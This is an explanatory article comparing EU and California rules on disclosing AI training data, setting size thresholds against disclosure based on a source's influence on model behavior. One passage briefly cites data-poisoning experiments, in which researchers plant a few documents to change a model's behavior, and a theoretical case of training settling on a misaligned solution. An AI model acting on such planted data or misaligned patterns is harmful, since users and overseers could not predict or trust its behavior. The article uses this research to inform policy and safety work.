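# Training data disclosure: volume share or influence on model behavior

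## What developers must now disclose about training data

Training data disclosure is a developer's public description of the text, images, sound and video used to train an AI model. For years, developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) chose how much to disclose. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required them to publish a summary of their training content on an official form, and since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required similar documentation.

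Neither law requires developers to list every source, so regulators have to decide which sources developers must name and which they may describe loosely. The EU bases this mostly on size. Developers must name and link to a public dataset only if it exceeds a certain share of the data. Critics argue that a source can make up a tiny share of the data and still change what the model does, so disclosure should depend on influence instead of volume.

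### How a model learns from its data

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Developers also count text in tokens. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

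In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the developer trains the model on trillions of tokens of web pages, computer code, books, papers and forum threads. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. The developer therefore follows with post-training, a set of much smaller stages. Typically, it trains the model on worked examples of good answers, then has people or other models compare rival answers and adjusts the parameters to make the preferred ones more likely. It also rewards the model for solving problems whose solutions a computer can check. Post-training shapes much of the behavior users notice, such as the model's tone and how readily it refuses requests.

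Developers filter out low-quality data, remove duplicates, and choose a data mixture, which sets how much of the training comes from each source. They might train the model on an encyclopedia four times and a raw web crawl only once. A source's size can therefore mean either how much text it contains or how much of the training it makes up.

A source's volume share is its size as a fraction of the data it is counted with. Its sampling weight is the fraction of training it actually fills, once repetition and up-weighting are counted. If source $i$ holds $n_i$ tokens and the model goes over it $e_i$ times on average, then

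$$\text{volume share}_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}, \qquad \text{sampling weight}_i = \frac{e_i\, n_i}{\sum_j e_j\, n_j}.$$

The two agree only when the model goes over every source the same number of times.

The influence of part of the training data is how much a particular behavior of the model would change if that part were removed or altered. Let $B(D)$ be some measured behavior of a model trained on data $D$, such as its score on a coding test or how often it refuses dangerous requests. The influence of a part $S$ on that behavior is then $B(D) - B(D \setminus S)$, the difference between the existing model and one trained without $S$. Influence depends on which behavior is measured, so Wikipedia may have a large influence on answers to trivia questions and none on arithmetic. A developer can look up a volume share in its file sizes and a sampling weight in its training settings, but influence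 involves a comparison with a second model that nobody has built.

### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model (a developer that places one on the EU market) to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the template for this training data summary and 34 paragraphs of guidance. All providers must use the template, including those that release their models free and open-source (European Commission, *General FAQ*). The template covers every stage from pre-training to post-training, including fine-tuning and alignment.

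A provider first reports the total size of its training data for each modality (text, image, audio, video) by ticking one of three boxes. For text, the boxes are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The boundaries for images are 1 million and 1 billion images, and those for audio and for video are 10,000 and 1 million hours. The middle range for text spans a factor of ten thousand, and the top range no longer distinguishes the largest models from much smaller ones. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, found GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark in the same top text range as SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters.

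Then come the sources, and here the level of detail depends on where the data came from.

A publicly available dataset is one that a third party has compiled and that anyone can download for free. The provider must name and link each "large" one, meaning any that exceeds 3% of the total size of the public datasets used for training in that modality. For the rest, a general description of the content is enough. The provider measures size after filtering and other pre-processing, and may not split a dataset to keep it below the threshold.

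A provider that scraped web pages, or had them scraped on its behalf, must name its crawlers (the programs that fetch the pages), state their purposes, their behavior and the months of collection, and comprehensively describe the kinds of sites scraped. It must also list the top 10% of internet domains by size of content scraped. Small and medium-sized firms need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used a site that is not on the list.

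The remaining categories have no size cutoff at all, which sounds stricter than it is, because they call for so little in the first place:

- For data licensed commercially from rightsholders, the provider ticks yes or no and marks the modalities. It need not name the licensor.
- For other private datasets from third parties, it names the main ones if their use is already publicly known, and otherwise describes them in general terms.
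- For user data, it discloses whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and describes those products.
- For synthetic data, meaning material that another AI model generated, it gives the modality and the name of the generating model if that model is on the market, or some information about the model if it is not.
- For everything else, including examples written or labeled by people whom the provider paid, it writes a narrative description.

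Providers do not have to give the exact mix of their training data, as paragraph 22 of the notice makes explicit. The Commission's stated reason is to balance transparency against trade secrets, and the AI Act's preamble refers to listing the "main" data collections.

At most 33 public datasets per modality can exceed the 3% threshold, because 34 would add up to more than 100%. A provider that uses a hundred public text datasets of equal size does not have to name any of them. The percentage is calculated over all public data for the modality, pre-training and post-training combined, so a billion-token public dataset that teaches the model to follow instructions falls below the threshold if the total includes web collections a thousand times its size. But the same dataset might have to be named in another company's summary. When a company modifies an existing model so heavily that it becomes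 a provider itself, its summary covers only the data used for the modification, and a billion tokens may exceed 3% of the public data in that smaller pool.

### One corpus, filled in

Suppose a large developer trains a text model on 12 trillion tokens: 8 trillion from public datasets, 3.9 trillion from its own scraping of 40 million domains, and 0.1 trillion from all other sources. The 3% threshold for public text is then 240 billion tokens.

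| Part of the corpus | Tokens | What the summary must contain |
|---|---|---|
| A few very large public web-text collections | 7.7 trillion | Name and link for each |
| A public code set | 200 billion (2.5% of public text) | General description, no name |
| A public book set | 100 billion (1.25% of public text) | General description, no name |
| The developer's own scraping | 3.9 trillion | Crawler details, description of sites, the 4 million largest domains |
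| Licensed, user and human-written data | 99.95 billion | Ticked boxes and short descriptions |
| Synthetic documents about how an AI should behave | 50 million | That synthetic text exists, and which model wrote it |

At the top of the form the developer ticks "more than 10 trillion tokens".

The code set and the book set go unnamed because the web collections beside them are so much larger, though even a hundred billion tokens is on the order of a million books. A set can also cross the naming threshold without changing. If the developer used 6 trillion tokens of public data instead of 8 trillion, and scraped the other 2 trillion itself, the threshold would fall to 180 billion tokens. The code set would then make up 3.3% of the public data and would have to be named.

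Now suppose the developer considers the books high quality and trains on them four times, and on everything else once. The books then make up 400 billion of the 12.3 trillion tokens the model processes, a sampling weight of about 3.3%, although their volume share of the whole corpus is 0.8%. If repetitions counted, the books would make up 4.8% of the public text, well above the threshold for naming a dataset. But the template uses a dataset's size after pre-processing and doesn't mention repetition, so on the natural reading the books count once and the developer does not have to name them.

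The list of scraped domains would include 4 million and omit 36 million. The omitted domains average at most 97,500 tokens each, and the true figure would be far lower because a few big sites hold much of the web's text. Even so, they could easily include a specialist's blog or a local newspaper. A small firm with the same crawl would list only 1,000 domains. Pages taken from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes free copies of much of the web, are treated differently. The template classes Common Crawl's snapshots as public datasets, so a developer that uses one instead of fetching the pages itself must name the snapshot but does not have to list the domains.

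The 50 million synthetic tokens make up one part in 240,000 of the corpus. No cutoff excludes them, and the developer must disclose that it used synthetic text. But the synthetic-data section has no field for what the text is about. An outsider would learn, for instance, that the developer's previous model generated some training data, but could not tell whether that data was documents meant to shape the new model's values or algebra practice problems. The developer could describe the content in the optional comments box. If the developer published the documents as a free dataset, they would move to the public section, where they would fall short of the 3% threshold by a factor of nearly 5,000.

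The template therefore shows fairly well where most of the tokens came from. Whether it also helps explain the model's behavior depends on how closely a source's influence follows its volume, which has to be tested by experiment.

### California's AB 2013

California's legislature went about it differently. Under the statute, now California Civil Code section 3111, a developer that makes a generative AI system available to Californians must post documentation on its website, including a "high-level summary" of the datasets used. The summary has twelve items:

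1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets further the intended purpose of the system;
3. the number of data points, for which general ranges will do;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
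8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and for what purpose;
10. the period in which the data were collected;
11. when the developer first used them;
12. whether it uses synthetic data generation.

The duty applies to systems released since the start of 2022. The act exempts systems whose only purpose is to help ensure security and integrity or to operate aircraft, as well as those built for national security and offered only to federal bodies. Under the act's definitions, which AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces, training includes fine-tuning, testing and validation.

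The first item has no size cutoff, so read literally, it covers the code and book sets in the invented corpus as well as the giant web collections. But Parker, in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, points out that the legislature left "high-level" undefined and provided no compliance mechanism. A developer could answer "publicly available web data, licensed content and open datasets" and argue that it had summarized its sources at a high level. Without a required level of detail, the lack of a cutoff does less to ensure that smaller datasets are disclosed. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has challenged the law in court.

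The second item, which has no counterpart in the EU form, requires a developer to describe how the datasets "further the intended purpose" of its system. This is the closest either law comes to requiring an explanation of what the data does. For the 50 million tokens on how an AI should behave, a candid answer would be that they are meant to make the model honest, cautious, or whatever else the developer wanted. However, under the twelfth item, which covers synthetic data, the developer "may" describe the purpose, so a lawyer could argue that explaining synthetic data is optional. The California documentation also would not show whether the data had the effect the developer intended, or whether it had effects that nobody chose.

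### Compliance so far

The EU duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The large developers mostly ignored it for the first months. In December 2025 the think tank Open Future noted in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series had all been released in the EU with only very brief descriptions in their accompanying documents and no meaningful summary. In March 2026 Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that it had still found no summary from any leading developer.

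*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on quality. It breaks the template down into 242 checks, with separate ones for the provider's name and contact details, for example. Each check belongs to one of six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score. An evaluator scores each check 1, 0.5 or 0, weighted by importance, and a second person verifies the result. Averages over the sections of the form then determine letter grades from A to F.

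In January 2026 the graders found five documents to grade. The summary for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A file accompanying Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. Microsoft had not labeled it as an EU summary, and the graders included it only because its structure resembled the template. Microsoft answered one of the file's yes-or-no questions with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

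Enforcement changed the numbers more than the grades. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's body for these rules, gained the power to request documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the news site Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de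 détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Such requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission has since put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but those described in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) concern safety incidents and the monitoring of new models.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, keeps a running count of published and missing summaries. In *Enforcement day is here!* (2026), dated 7 August, it had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing. By 2 December its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries found, 64 of them graded, and 46 missing. Some of the growth comes from early filing. Twelve of the sixteen summaries awaiting a grade are Microsoft's, and several of those cover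 old models, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, whose summaries are not due until 2027. The count of missing summaries is preliminary and could be too high or too low. It could be too high because it includes GPT-5.6 Sol, which the summary for GPT-5.6 Luna might cover if one model derives from the other. It could be too low because neither the found list nor the missing list includes any model from Alibaba or Moonshot, two of the most prominent Chinese developers.

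Of the 64 graded summaries, 46 have a C or C+ for transparency, and 27 have a D+ or worse for usefulness. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scores above C+ for either. The high grades go to Apertus and to smaller, mostly open projects such as Pleias and OpenLLM France.

A grade measures how well a provider filled in the form, which is not quite the same as whether it obeyed the law or how much the public now knows. Blankvoort and colleagues count the optional fields as if they were mandatory, so a summary that meets only the legal minimum loses marks. They also leave out checks that do not apply. Bria AI, for example, trained its image model solely on licensed data and got a B+ and an A in the January grading, though the template requires almost no detail about such data. The graders also cannot inspect a training corpus to check whether the answers are true. The AI Office has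 the authority to investigate further, but the Commission's notice rules out checking whether a provider used a particular work.

As of August, the AI Accountability Lab had found no provider that listed the specific websites it crawls, although the template explicitly calls for the top 10% of domains. Most providers disclosed that they used Common Crawl but not which version, and because each version is a different snapshot of the web, readers can't tell what the data contained. Whether 10% is the right cutoff is disputed, but the cutoff has hardly been tested because the large developers had not produced a list at all.

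The Commission has not revised the template. The notice provides for a review "where necessary", possibly before enforcement began, but the French page for the form, the European Commission's *Avis explicatif et modèle pour le résumé public du contenu* (2025), still carried the July 2025 version in late August 2026, and no later one has surfaced. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission repeated the phrase "where necessary" and promised to explore "complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get the information they need. In *Recommendations* (2026), the graders, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, propose six changes, none of which would alter a size cutoff. The changes include more structured questions, a guide to what each field should contain, and a central public portal for all the summaries.

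## The case for disclosing by volume

The argument for a size cutoff starts with the purpose of the summary. According to the AI Act's preamble, the summary should help people with "legitimate interests" in the training data, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights. In its notice, the European Commission describes five ways it could do so:

- Copyright holders can learn what content developers used, which they need to know before they can go to court.
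- People whose personal data ended up in training can find information about scraping and user data in one place.
- Companies that build products on a model can judge how diverse its data is and correct for gaps that might lead to discrimination or neglect of some languages and cultures.
- Researchers can study a model's limitations and the risks that come with its data.
- Users and businesses can see whether a developer trained its model on another model's outputs or on its customers' data.

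### Whether a developer used a work

Copyright holders who sue a developer must first prove that it trained on their work. Matulionyte's *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* describes how hard that is without disclosure. A court can order a developer to hand over records, but many authors cannot afford the process, and the developer may have destroyed the data by then. When The New York Times sued OpenAI, it pointed to the known training data of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because OpenAI had published nothing about GPT-4's. Authors who would rather sell a license than sue need the same information.

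Copyright and privacy rights can apply to training data regardless of its effect on the model. EU law lets developers copy works for commercial training unless the rightsholder has opted out. A developer that copies an opted-out novel infringes copyright whether the novel improved the model's prose or had no measurable effect. Privacy law also lets people ask a company to show them or erase their personal data without proving that the data changed anything.

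Matulionyte cites three American scholars, Matthew Sag, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman, who argue that authors have no legitimate interest in knowing what a developer used because training is fair use under US copyright law. But the two 2025 US rulings that found fair use also described situations that fair use would not cover, such as downloading books from pirate sites, and the argument does not apply in countries without a fair use rule.

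A size cutoff is still a crude way to tell authors whether their work was used. An author whose website falls below the cutoff cannot find out from the summary and has to rely on the voluntary lookup that the Commission recommends. The argument from rights also applies less well to diversity and research. To judge diversity, a company needs proportions, such as how much of the text is in Portuguese, and the template does not require them. Researchers who study a model's risks need to know how the data affects its behavior.

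Supporters of the cutoff can answer that the law calls for a summary. The preamble describes it as "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and gives "large private or public databases or data archives" as examples of what to list. The Commission therefore requires finer detail only where people need it to exercise their rights, and lets developers keep secret how they select data and train on it. It requires little about licensed data because the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know about the use. That reasoning works for copyright, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what the licensed data contains.

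The Commission considered influence in one place, a footnote to the notice about documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question. It acknowledged that their influence on the answers "may be significant", but left disclosure voluntary because the Act covers only training.

### Why size is practical to count

A developer can count its data as soon as it has assembled and filtered it, well before training ends. The count is therefore ready long before the developer must publish the summary, which is due by the day the model goes on the EU market. Counting doesn't require choosing which behavior to measure or training a second model for comparison. Two people who count the same files in the same unit get the same number, so an inspector can check a developer's figure against its records.

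Open datasets show that disclosure takes little work when the records exist. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, stores the address of every page and the date it was collected, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). The study sampled 25,000 addresses from each release and checked which sites now block Common Crawl. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that, by August 2025, blocked Common Crawl's crawler from those pages. Copyright holders and privacy regulators could run checks like this on commercial models if they knew the sources.

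### How much of the web a domain list covers

A list of domains is of limited use unless the listed sites hold most of the text. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied three open corpora built from Common Crawl: C4, with 15.9 million domains; RefinedWeb, with 33.2 million; and Dolma, with 45.2 million. A list of the top 10% of domains in each corpus would contain 1.6 million to 4.5 million names.

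There does not seem to be a published figure for how much of the text those names would cover, but other measurements allow a rough estimate. In the 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl that *Organize the Web* (2025) analyzes, the number of documents per domain roughly follows Zipf's law, under which size is inversely proportional to rank, so the hundredth-largest domain has a hundredth as many documents as the largest. If a corpus of $N$ domains followed this law exactly, the top 10% would hold a share of

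$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{N/10} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{N} 1/r} \approx \frac{\ln(N/10)+0.58}{\ln N+0.58}.$$

That comes to about 87% for both C4 and Dolma. However, the law overstates the share of the largest sites. It would give the biggest domain in C4 about 6% of the text, while *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) puts the actual leader, patents.google.com, below 0.05%. Replacing $1/r$ with $1/(r+175)$ flattens the top of the curve enough to match, and lowers the estimate to about 80%. Both estimates are rough because they apply a pattern in document counts to tokens, but a top-10% list probably covers most of the text in a broad crawl.

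In the invented corpus, the 36 million unlisted domains would then hold 13% to 20% of the scraped text, or roughly 14,000 to 22,000 tokens each. On the same two curves, a small firm's 1,000 domains would cover only 17% to 44% of a crawl like C4. Narrower collections are more concentrated. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic websites, 37 hosts supply half the tokens taken from web pages.

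The unlisted sites differ in kind from the biggest ones. Longpre and colleagues classified the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each corpus and a random sample of 2,000 others.

| Type of site | Share of the top 2,000 | Share of the random sample |
|---|---|---|
| News and periodicals | 50% | 5% |
| Encyclopedias and databases | 11% | 0.4% |
| Blogs | 4% | 15% |
| Organizations' and personal websites | 13% | 71% |

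Since nine in ten domains would go unlisted, the random sample gives a fair idea of who is left out. If anything, it overrepresents better-known sites, because the researchers drew it from domains present in all three corpora. A size-ranked list is therefore much more likely to help a newspaper publisher than a blogger or a small charity. Yet the same researchers estimate that organizations' and personal websites together supply about half of C4's tokens, even though few of these sites are individually large.

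A domain list can also miss republished work, so a newspaper whose domain isn't listed could still have much of its work in the corpus. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed every document in FineWeb-Edu whose site barred AI crawlers as of January 2025. The share of documents containing a 50-token passage that also appeared in pages from nytimes.com fell from 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

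### Tokens, bytes or items

The Commission requires developers to rank domains by "the size of the content scraped" but does not define size. The boxes for total training data use tokens, images and hours, though developers may report the amount of text in another unit. Open Future, a think tank, asks in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) whether companies should measure file size, tokens, processing time or the effect on the model's performance, and warns that they will choose whichever lets them disclose least.

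The choice of unit can change the result a great deal. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, analyzed 7.9 million PDF files from Common Crawl and found that 3% of those containing any text held half of all the tokens. Files made with TeX, the typesetting system common in mathematics and physics, made up 1.7% of the documents but 4.1% of the tokens. If they formed a separate public dataset, they would pass a 3% threshold measured in tokens but not one measured in documents. Shares measured in bytes differ again, because images and fonts take up much of a PDF. At the time, Common Crawl cut off every file at one mebibyte, about a million bytes, which discarded 82% of the bytes in the files it truncated. Those files made up 23% of the collection's documents but held 63% of its tokens.

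Byte counts also distort comparisons between languages. In the standard encoding for web text, a Greek or Bulgarian letter takes two bytes and an English letter takes one, so a Bulgarian site looks nearly twice as large as an English site with the same number of letters. Token counts are closer to measuring what the model processes, but developers split text in different ways, so the same page can yield different counts for different models.

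Combining text, images and video in one ranking is even harder. Suppose a developer scrapes a billion tokens from a news site, about 4 gigabytes of text, and 1,000 hours from a video site, about 1,000 gigabytes. The video site is 250 times larger by file size, but if it has 5,000 clips and the news site has a million articles, the news site is 200 times larger by number of items. The template requires a ranking "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable", but that wording does not specify which measure to use. Open Future points out that in a mostly text corpus, one merged list could leave out specialized image and video sources that the model's other abilities depend on.

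The Commission dropped clearer wording from an earlier draft, which required the top 10% of domains for each modality, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model*. Two weeks after the final version came out, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the Commission was preparing further guidance but had declined to comment. The Commission's FAQ repeats the 10% rule without clarifying the unit or the modalities, and describes the template as the "sole guidance" for the summaries.

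These are serious flaws in the drafting, but they can be fixed without giving up volume. The Commission could require separate lists that rank text by tokens, images by number, and audio and video by hours, the units already on the form. Image lists would still need care, because a site's pictures are often stored on another company's servers. In LAION-2B-en, a dataset of captioned images, more than 6% of the entries come from cdn.shopify.com. Shopify stores pictures there for many online shops, so a domain list would include Shopify but none of the shops.

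### The rival formula

Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation published a blueprint for the template in 2024. For scraped data, they proposed a weighted list of the top 5% of domains or 100,000 domains, calculated separately for each modality. This is in some respects less demanding than the rule the Commission adopted, which would require 1.6 million names for C4. The top 5% of C4's domains is about 800,000 domains, which would cover an estimated 74% to 83% of the text on the two curves above, and 100,000 domains would cover 56% to 70%.

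The blueprint's advantages are its separate lists and its weights. With separate lists, nobody has to compare hours of video with tokens of text, and a large text source cannot displace an image source. Weights would let a reader distinguish a site that supplied a twentieth of the text from one that supplied a millionth. But the formula does not specify the unit within each modality, so a developer could still choose between tokens and bytes for text. It also leaves out small sites and does not address republished work.

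Weights come close to revealing the data mix, which the Commission deliberately lets developers keep private. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that trade secrets in this area "need to be safeguarded at all costs". Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), written with Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla, disputes this. Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A dataset that anyone can download is not secret, and a summary does not let a competitor reconstruct the data. Lawmakers can also require disclosure of real trade secrets in the public interest.

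That reply is more convincing for dataset names than for their weights in the mix. A public dataset's name reveals nothing confidential about its contents, but a developer may have run expensive experiments before deciding to take five times as much from one public source as from another. Still, developers have not always considered the mix too sensitive to share. OpenAI published the composition of the training data for GPT-3, though not for GPT-4.

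### What an exact count would leave unexplained

Open Future also hoped that disclosure would help researchers see how the characteristics and size of datasets affect a model's behavior. An exact, weighted list would show them what to investigate, but they would still have to train models and compare them. Fan and colleagues did this with models of 1.5 billion parameters. They started with a corpus that already respected crawler bans and removed 1,158 news publishers, about 4% of its tokens. The average score on ten general tests fell only from 42.8 to 42.6. In other runs, adding back text from medical sites that barred crawlers noticeably changed the models' factual knowledge. Token counts alone could not have predicted either result, so supporters of disclosure by volume have to concede that even a perfect count does not explain a model's behavior.

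## The case for disclosing by influence

The argument for influence starts from the purpose that a size cutoff serves worst, which is helping people understand a model. It has four steps:

1. People want developers to disclose training data partly so that they can understand a model and predict what it will do.
2. The data that explains a model's behavior is the data that changed it.
3. A source's size is a poor guide to how much it changed the model.
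4. A size cutoff can therefore hide the sources that matter most.

Different people support different parts of this argument. The European Commission accepts the starting point, since it lists research into a model's limitations and risks among the uses of the summary. The claim that size is a poor guide is an empirical one, and the most striking evidence comes from poisoning experiments, in which researchers plant a few documents in the training data to change a model's behavior. No one seems to have turned the whole argument into a legal rule that defines influence, sets a threshold and provides a way to check compliance.

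### Explaining a model by its data

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest defense of the claim that data explains behavior. Two models can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers in different ways, so they may behave differently in situations that nobody tested. The researchers conclude that testing alone cannot show that a widely used system is safe. They want a science of how patterns in the data produce structure inside the model, and how that structure determines what the model does in new situations. They also point out that most current methods for making models behave well work by changing the data a model effectively learns from.

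This supports the idea that data matters more than it supports a list of influential sources. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are interested in patterns across the whole dataset, and they cite evidence that models learn the patterns behind more of the data's variation earlier and more reliably. That would often favor large sources. They also describe a theoretical case in which no single source is to blame. Suppose training could arrive at a simple but misaligned solution $u$ or a complex, well-behaved solution $v$ that fits the data better. Under a standard approximation from Bayesian statistics, $u$ wins after $n$ examples if

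$$n\,(\ell_u - \ell_v) < (\lambda_v - \lambda_u)\log n,$$

where $\ell$ is a solution's average error and $\lambda$ its complexity. With few enough examples, simplicity can outweigh accuracy. Real training may not follow this rule, but if it did, removing any one source might change nothing.

Researchers in data attribution, the family of methods that estimate influence from a trained model or its training run, focus on more immediate uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that if a developer can trace malicious behavior to particular training samples, it can filter out similar ones before training the next model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) calls explanation data attribution's "distinctive utility", and warns that the examples that most influenced a model are not necessarily the ones it should be trained on next.

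Measuring influence can also reveal effects that an honest description of the data would miss. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) builds a readable approximation of how a model decides whether to refuse a request, then estimates how individual training pairs changed it. A single pair about violent content also shifted how the approximation treated copyright requests, an effect that someone reading the pair would not have expected.

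Support for the claim about size is more scattered. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) cites computer science research that sometimes treats data quality as more important than dataset size, and adds that regulators often couldn't verify quality with the access current policies provide. Open Future came closest to bringing influence into the EU form when it asked whether "size" might mean impact on performance, but it asked only to show how unclear the rule is.

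### What governments might require

The nearest thing to a policy proposal comes from Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, a report from June 2024 based on research for the Future of Life Foundation. It discusses five possible uses of attribution, three of which involve public policy:

- Developers could pay royalties to the people whose data influenced an answer.
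- Outside auditors could query a model, see which training examples most affected its answers, and inspect those instead of reading the entire dataset.
- Regulators could require developers to show users the top attribution results for their own queries.

Cheng and colleagues thought mandatory public access was highly unlikely. Developers would resist exposing their data, regulators would have little interest in such a specialized tool, and the US government would not want to help Chinese competitors. Developers could limit what they expose by returning only the title or website of a source, or only results from public datasets. Cheng and colleagues thought auditor access was more plausible, but the public would not learn from it which sources matter.

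They expected accurate attribution to take two to five years for the largest models (mid-2026 to mid-2029) and less time for fine-tuned models, which learn from far fewer examples. They saw the main benefit in technical safety research and considered the wider social benefits marginal. Attribution might increase risk, because developers could use it to choose better data and build more capable models faster.

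Outsiders could not estimate influence from a public summary. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that attribution fails without the training data. Under any influence rule, the developer or someone with access to its data would have to produce the estimates.

### Models that share most of their data

Open Future suggested in its post on missing summaries that developers may be reluctant to admit how similar their data is. It thinks all the major developers pre-train on "essentially the same underlying corpus" of public material, so properly completed forms would contain nearly identical lists of top domains.

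If so, those lists could not explain why one model refuses more requests than another or writes better code. The small parts of the training data that the form barely describes, such as human-written examples and synthetic documents, are obvious candidates for the explanation. Open Future does not make this argument. It concludes that lawmakers should think more about sharing the value of AI with the people who produce public information.

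The inference is plausible but weak. Open Future asserts the overlap without measuring it, and large developers have not published the lists needed to check it. Models that start from the same web data can still differ because developers filter and weight the data differently, choose different model sizes, or reward different behavior in post-training.

### Allergens on food labels

Food law already bases disclosure on both amount and effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1169/2011* (2011) requires labels to list ingredients in descending order of weight, though those below 2% of the product may appear in any order at the end. Manufacturers must also name allergens and make them stand out, for example in bold type. The regulation lists fourteen groups of allergens, including peanuts, milk and celery, and sets a minimum amount for disclosure only for sulphites, at 10 milligrams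 per kilogram or liter.

Several food-labelling exemptions for small amounts do not cover allergens. When interchangeable ingredients make up less than 2% of a food, the European Union lets manufacturers write "contains … and/or …", unless one of them is an allergen. Manufacturers can also usually leave out processing aids, which are substances used in production that may leave traces in the food, unless they are allergenic.

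The AI template looks lax next to food labelling rules, even leaving aside those on allergens. An ingredient that makes up 1% of a biscuit normally appears on the label, but a public dataset that makes up 1% of the public text can go unnamed. Food manufacturers must also state the quantity of an ingredient that is essential to distinguish a food from similar products. If most models share the same web text, the natural equivalent of that ingredient would be the data that distinguishes one model from the others.

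Regulators know which foods cause allergies, and peanuts can harm an allergic person whether they are in a biscuit or a sauce. A dataset's effect, though, depends on the model, the other data and the stage of training, and nobody has a list of data types equivalent to the fourteen listed allergens. The allergen rule requires manufacturers to name ingredients from categories with known effects, but not to measure those effects in each product. A similar rule for AI would require developers to name certain kinds of data, however small the amount, without having to calculate the influence of each source.

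*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) discusses a label for AI models that would list the raw materials, such as training data, alongside the "nutritional content", meaning the model's known abilities, weaknesses and biases. Disclosure by influence would go further by connecting the two lists.

### Materiality in financial reports

Accountants use a more flexible test. Information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it "could reasonably be expected to influence decisions" by the investors, lenders and other creditors who are the main readers of a company's accounts. This definition comes from the European Commission's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* (2025), the text of an international accounting standard prepared for adoption in the EU. An item can be material because of its nature, its size or both. Companies can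 obscure it by using vague language or by grouping it with unlike items.

*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), issued by staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, applies a similar test to small errors. Under the bulletin, a company that overstates its net income by 4%, for example, should not dismiss the error just because it falls below a 5% rule of thumb. A percentage can be a first step, but a small error may still matter if it turns a loss into a profit, increases managers' bonuses or conceals an unlawful transaction. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, had already said that materiality was "not a bright line cutoff of three or five percent", according to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*. The bulletin is staff guidance, not a formal rule, but experts still thought it worked well 25 years later, according to Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC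 guidance on materiality* (2024).

By this materiality standard, a 3% threshold for naming datasets would be acceptable as a starting point but not as the whole test. However, materiality concerns influence on a reader's decisions, while the argument here concerns influence on a model. For example, a novel that did nothing for the model can still matter to a reader because its author can sue for copyright infringement. A dataset may also noticeably change the model's tone without affecting anyone's decision to use the model.

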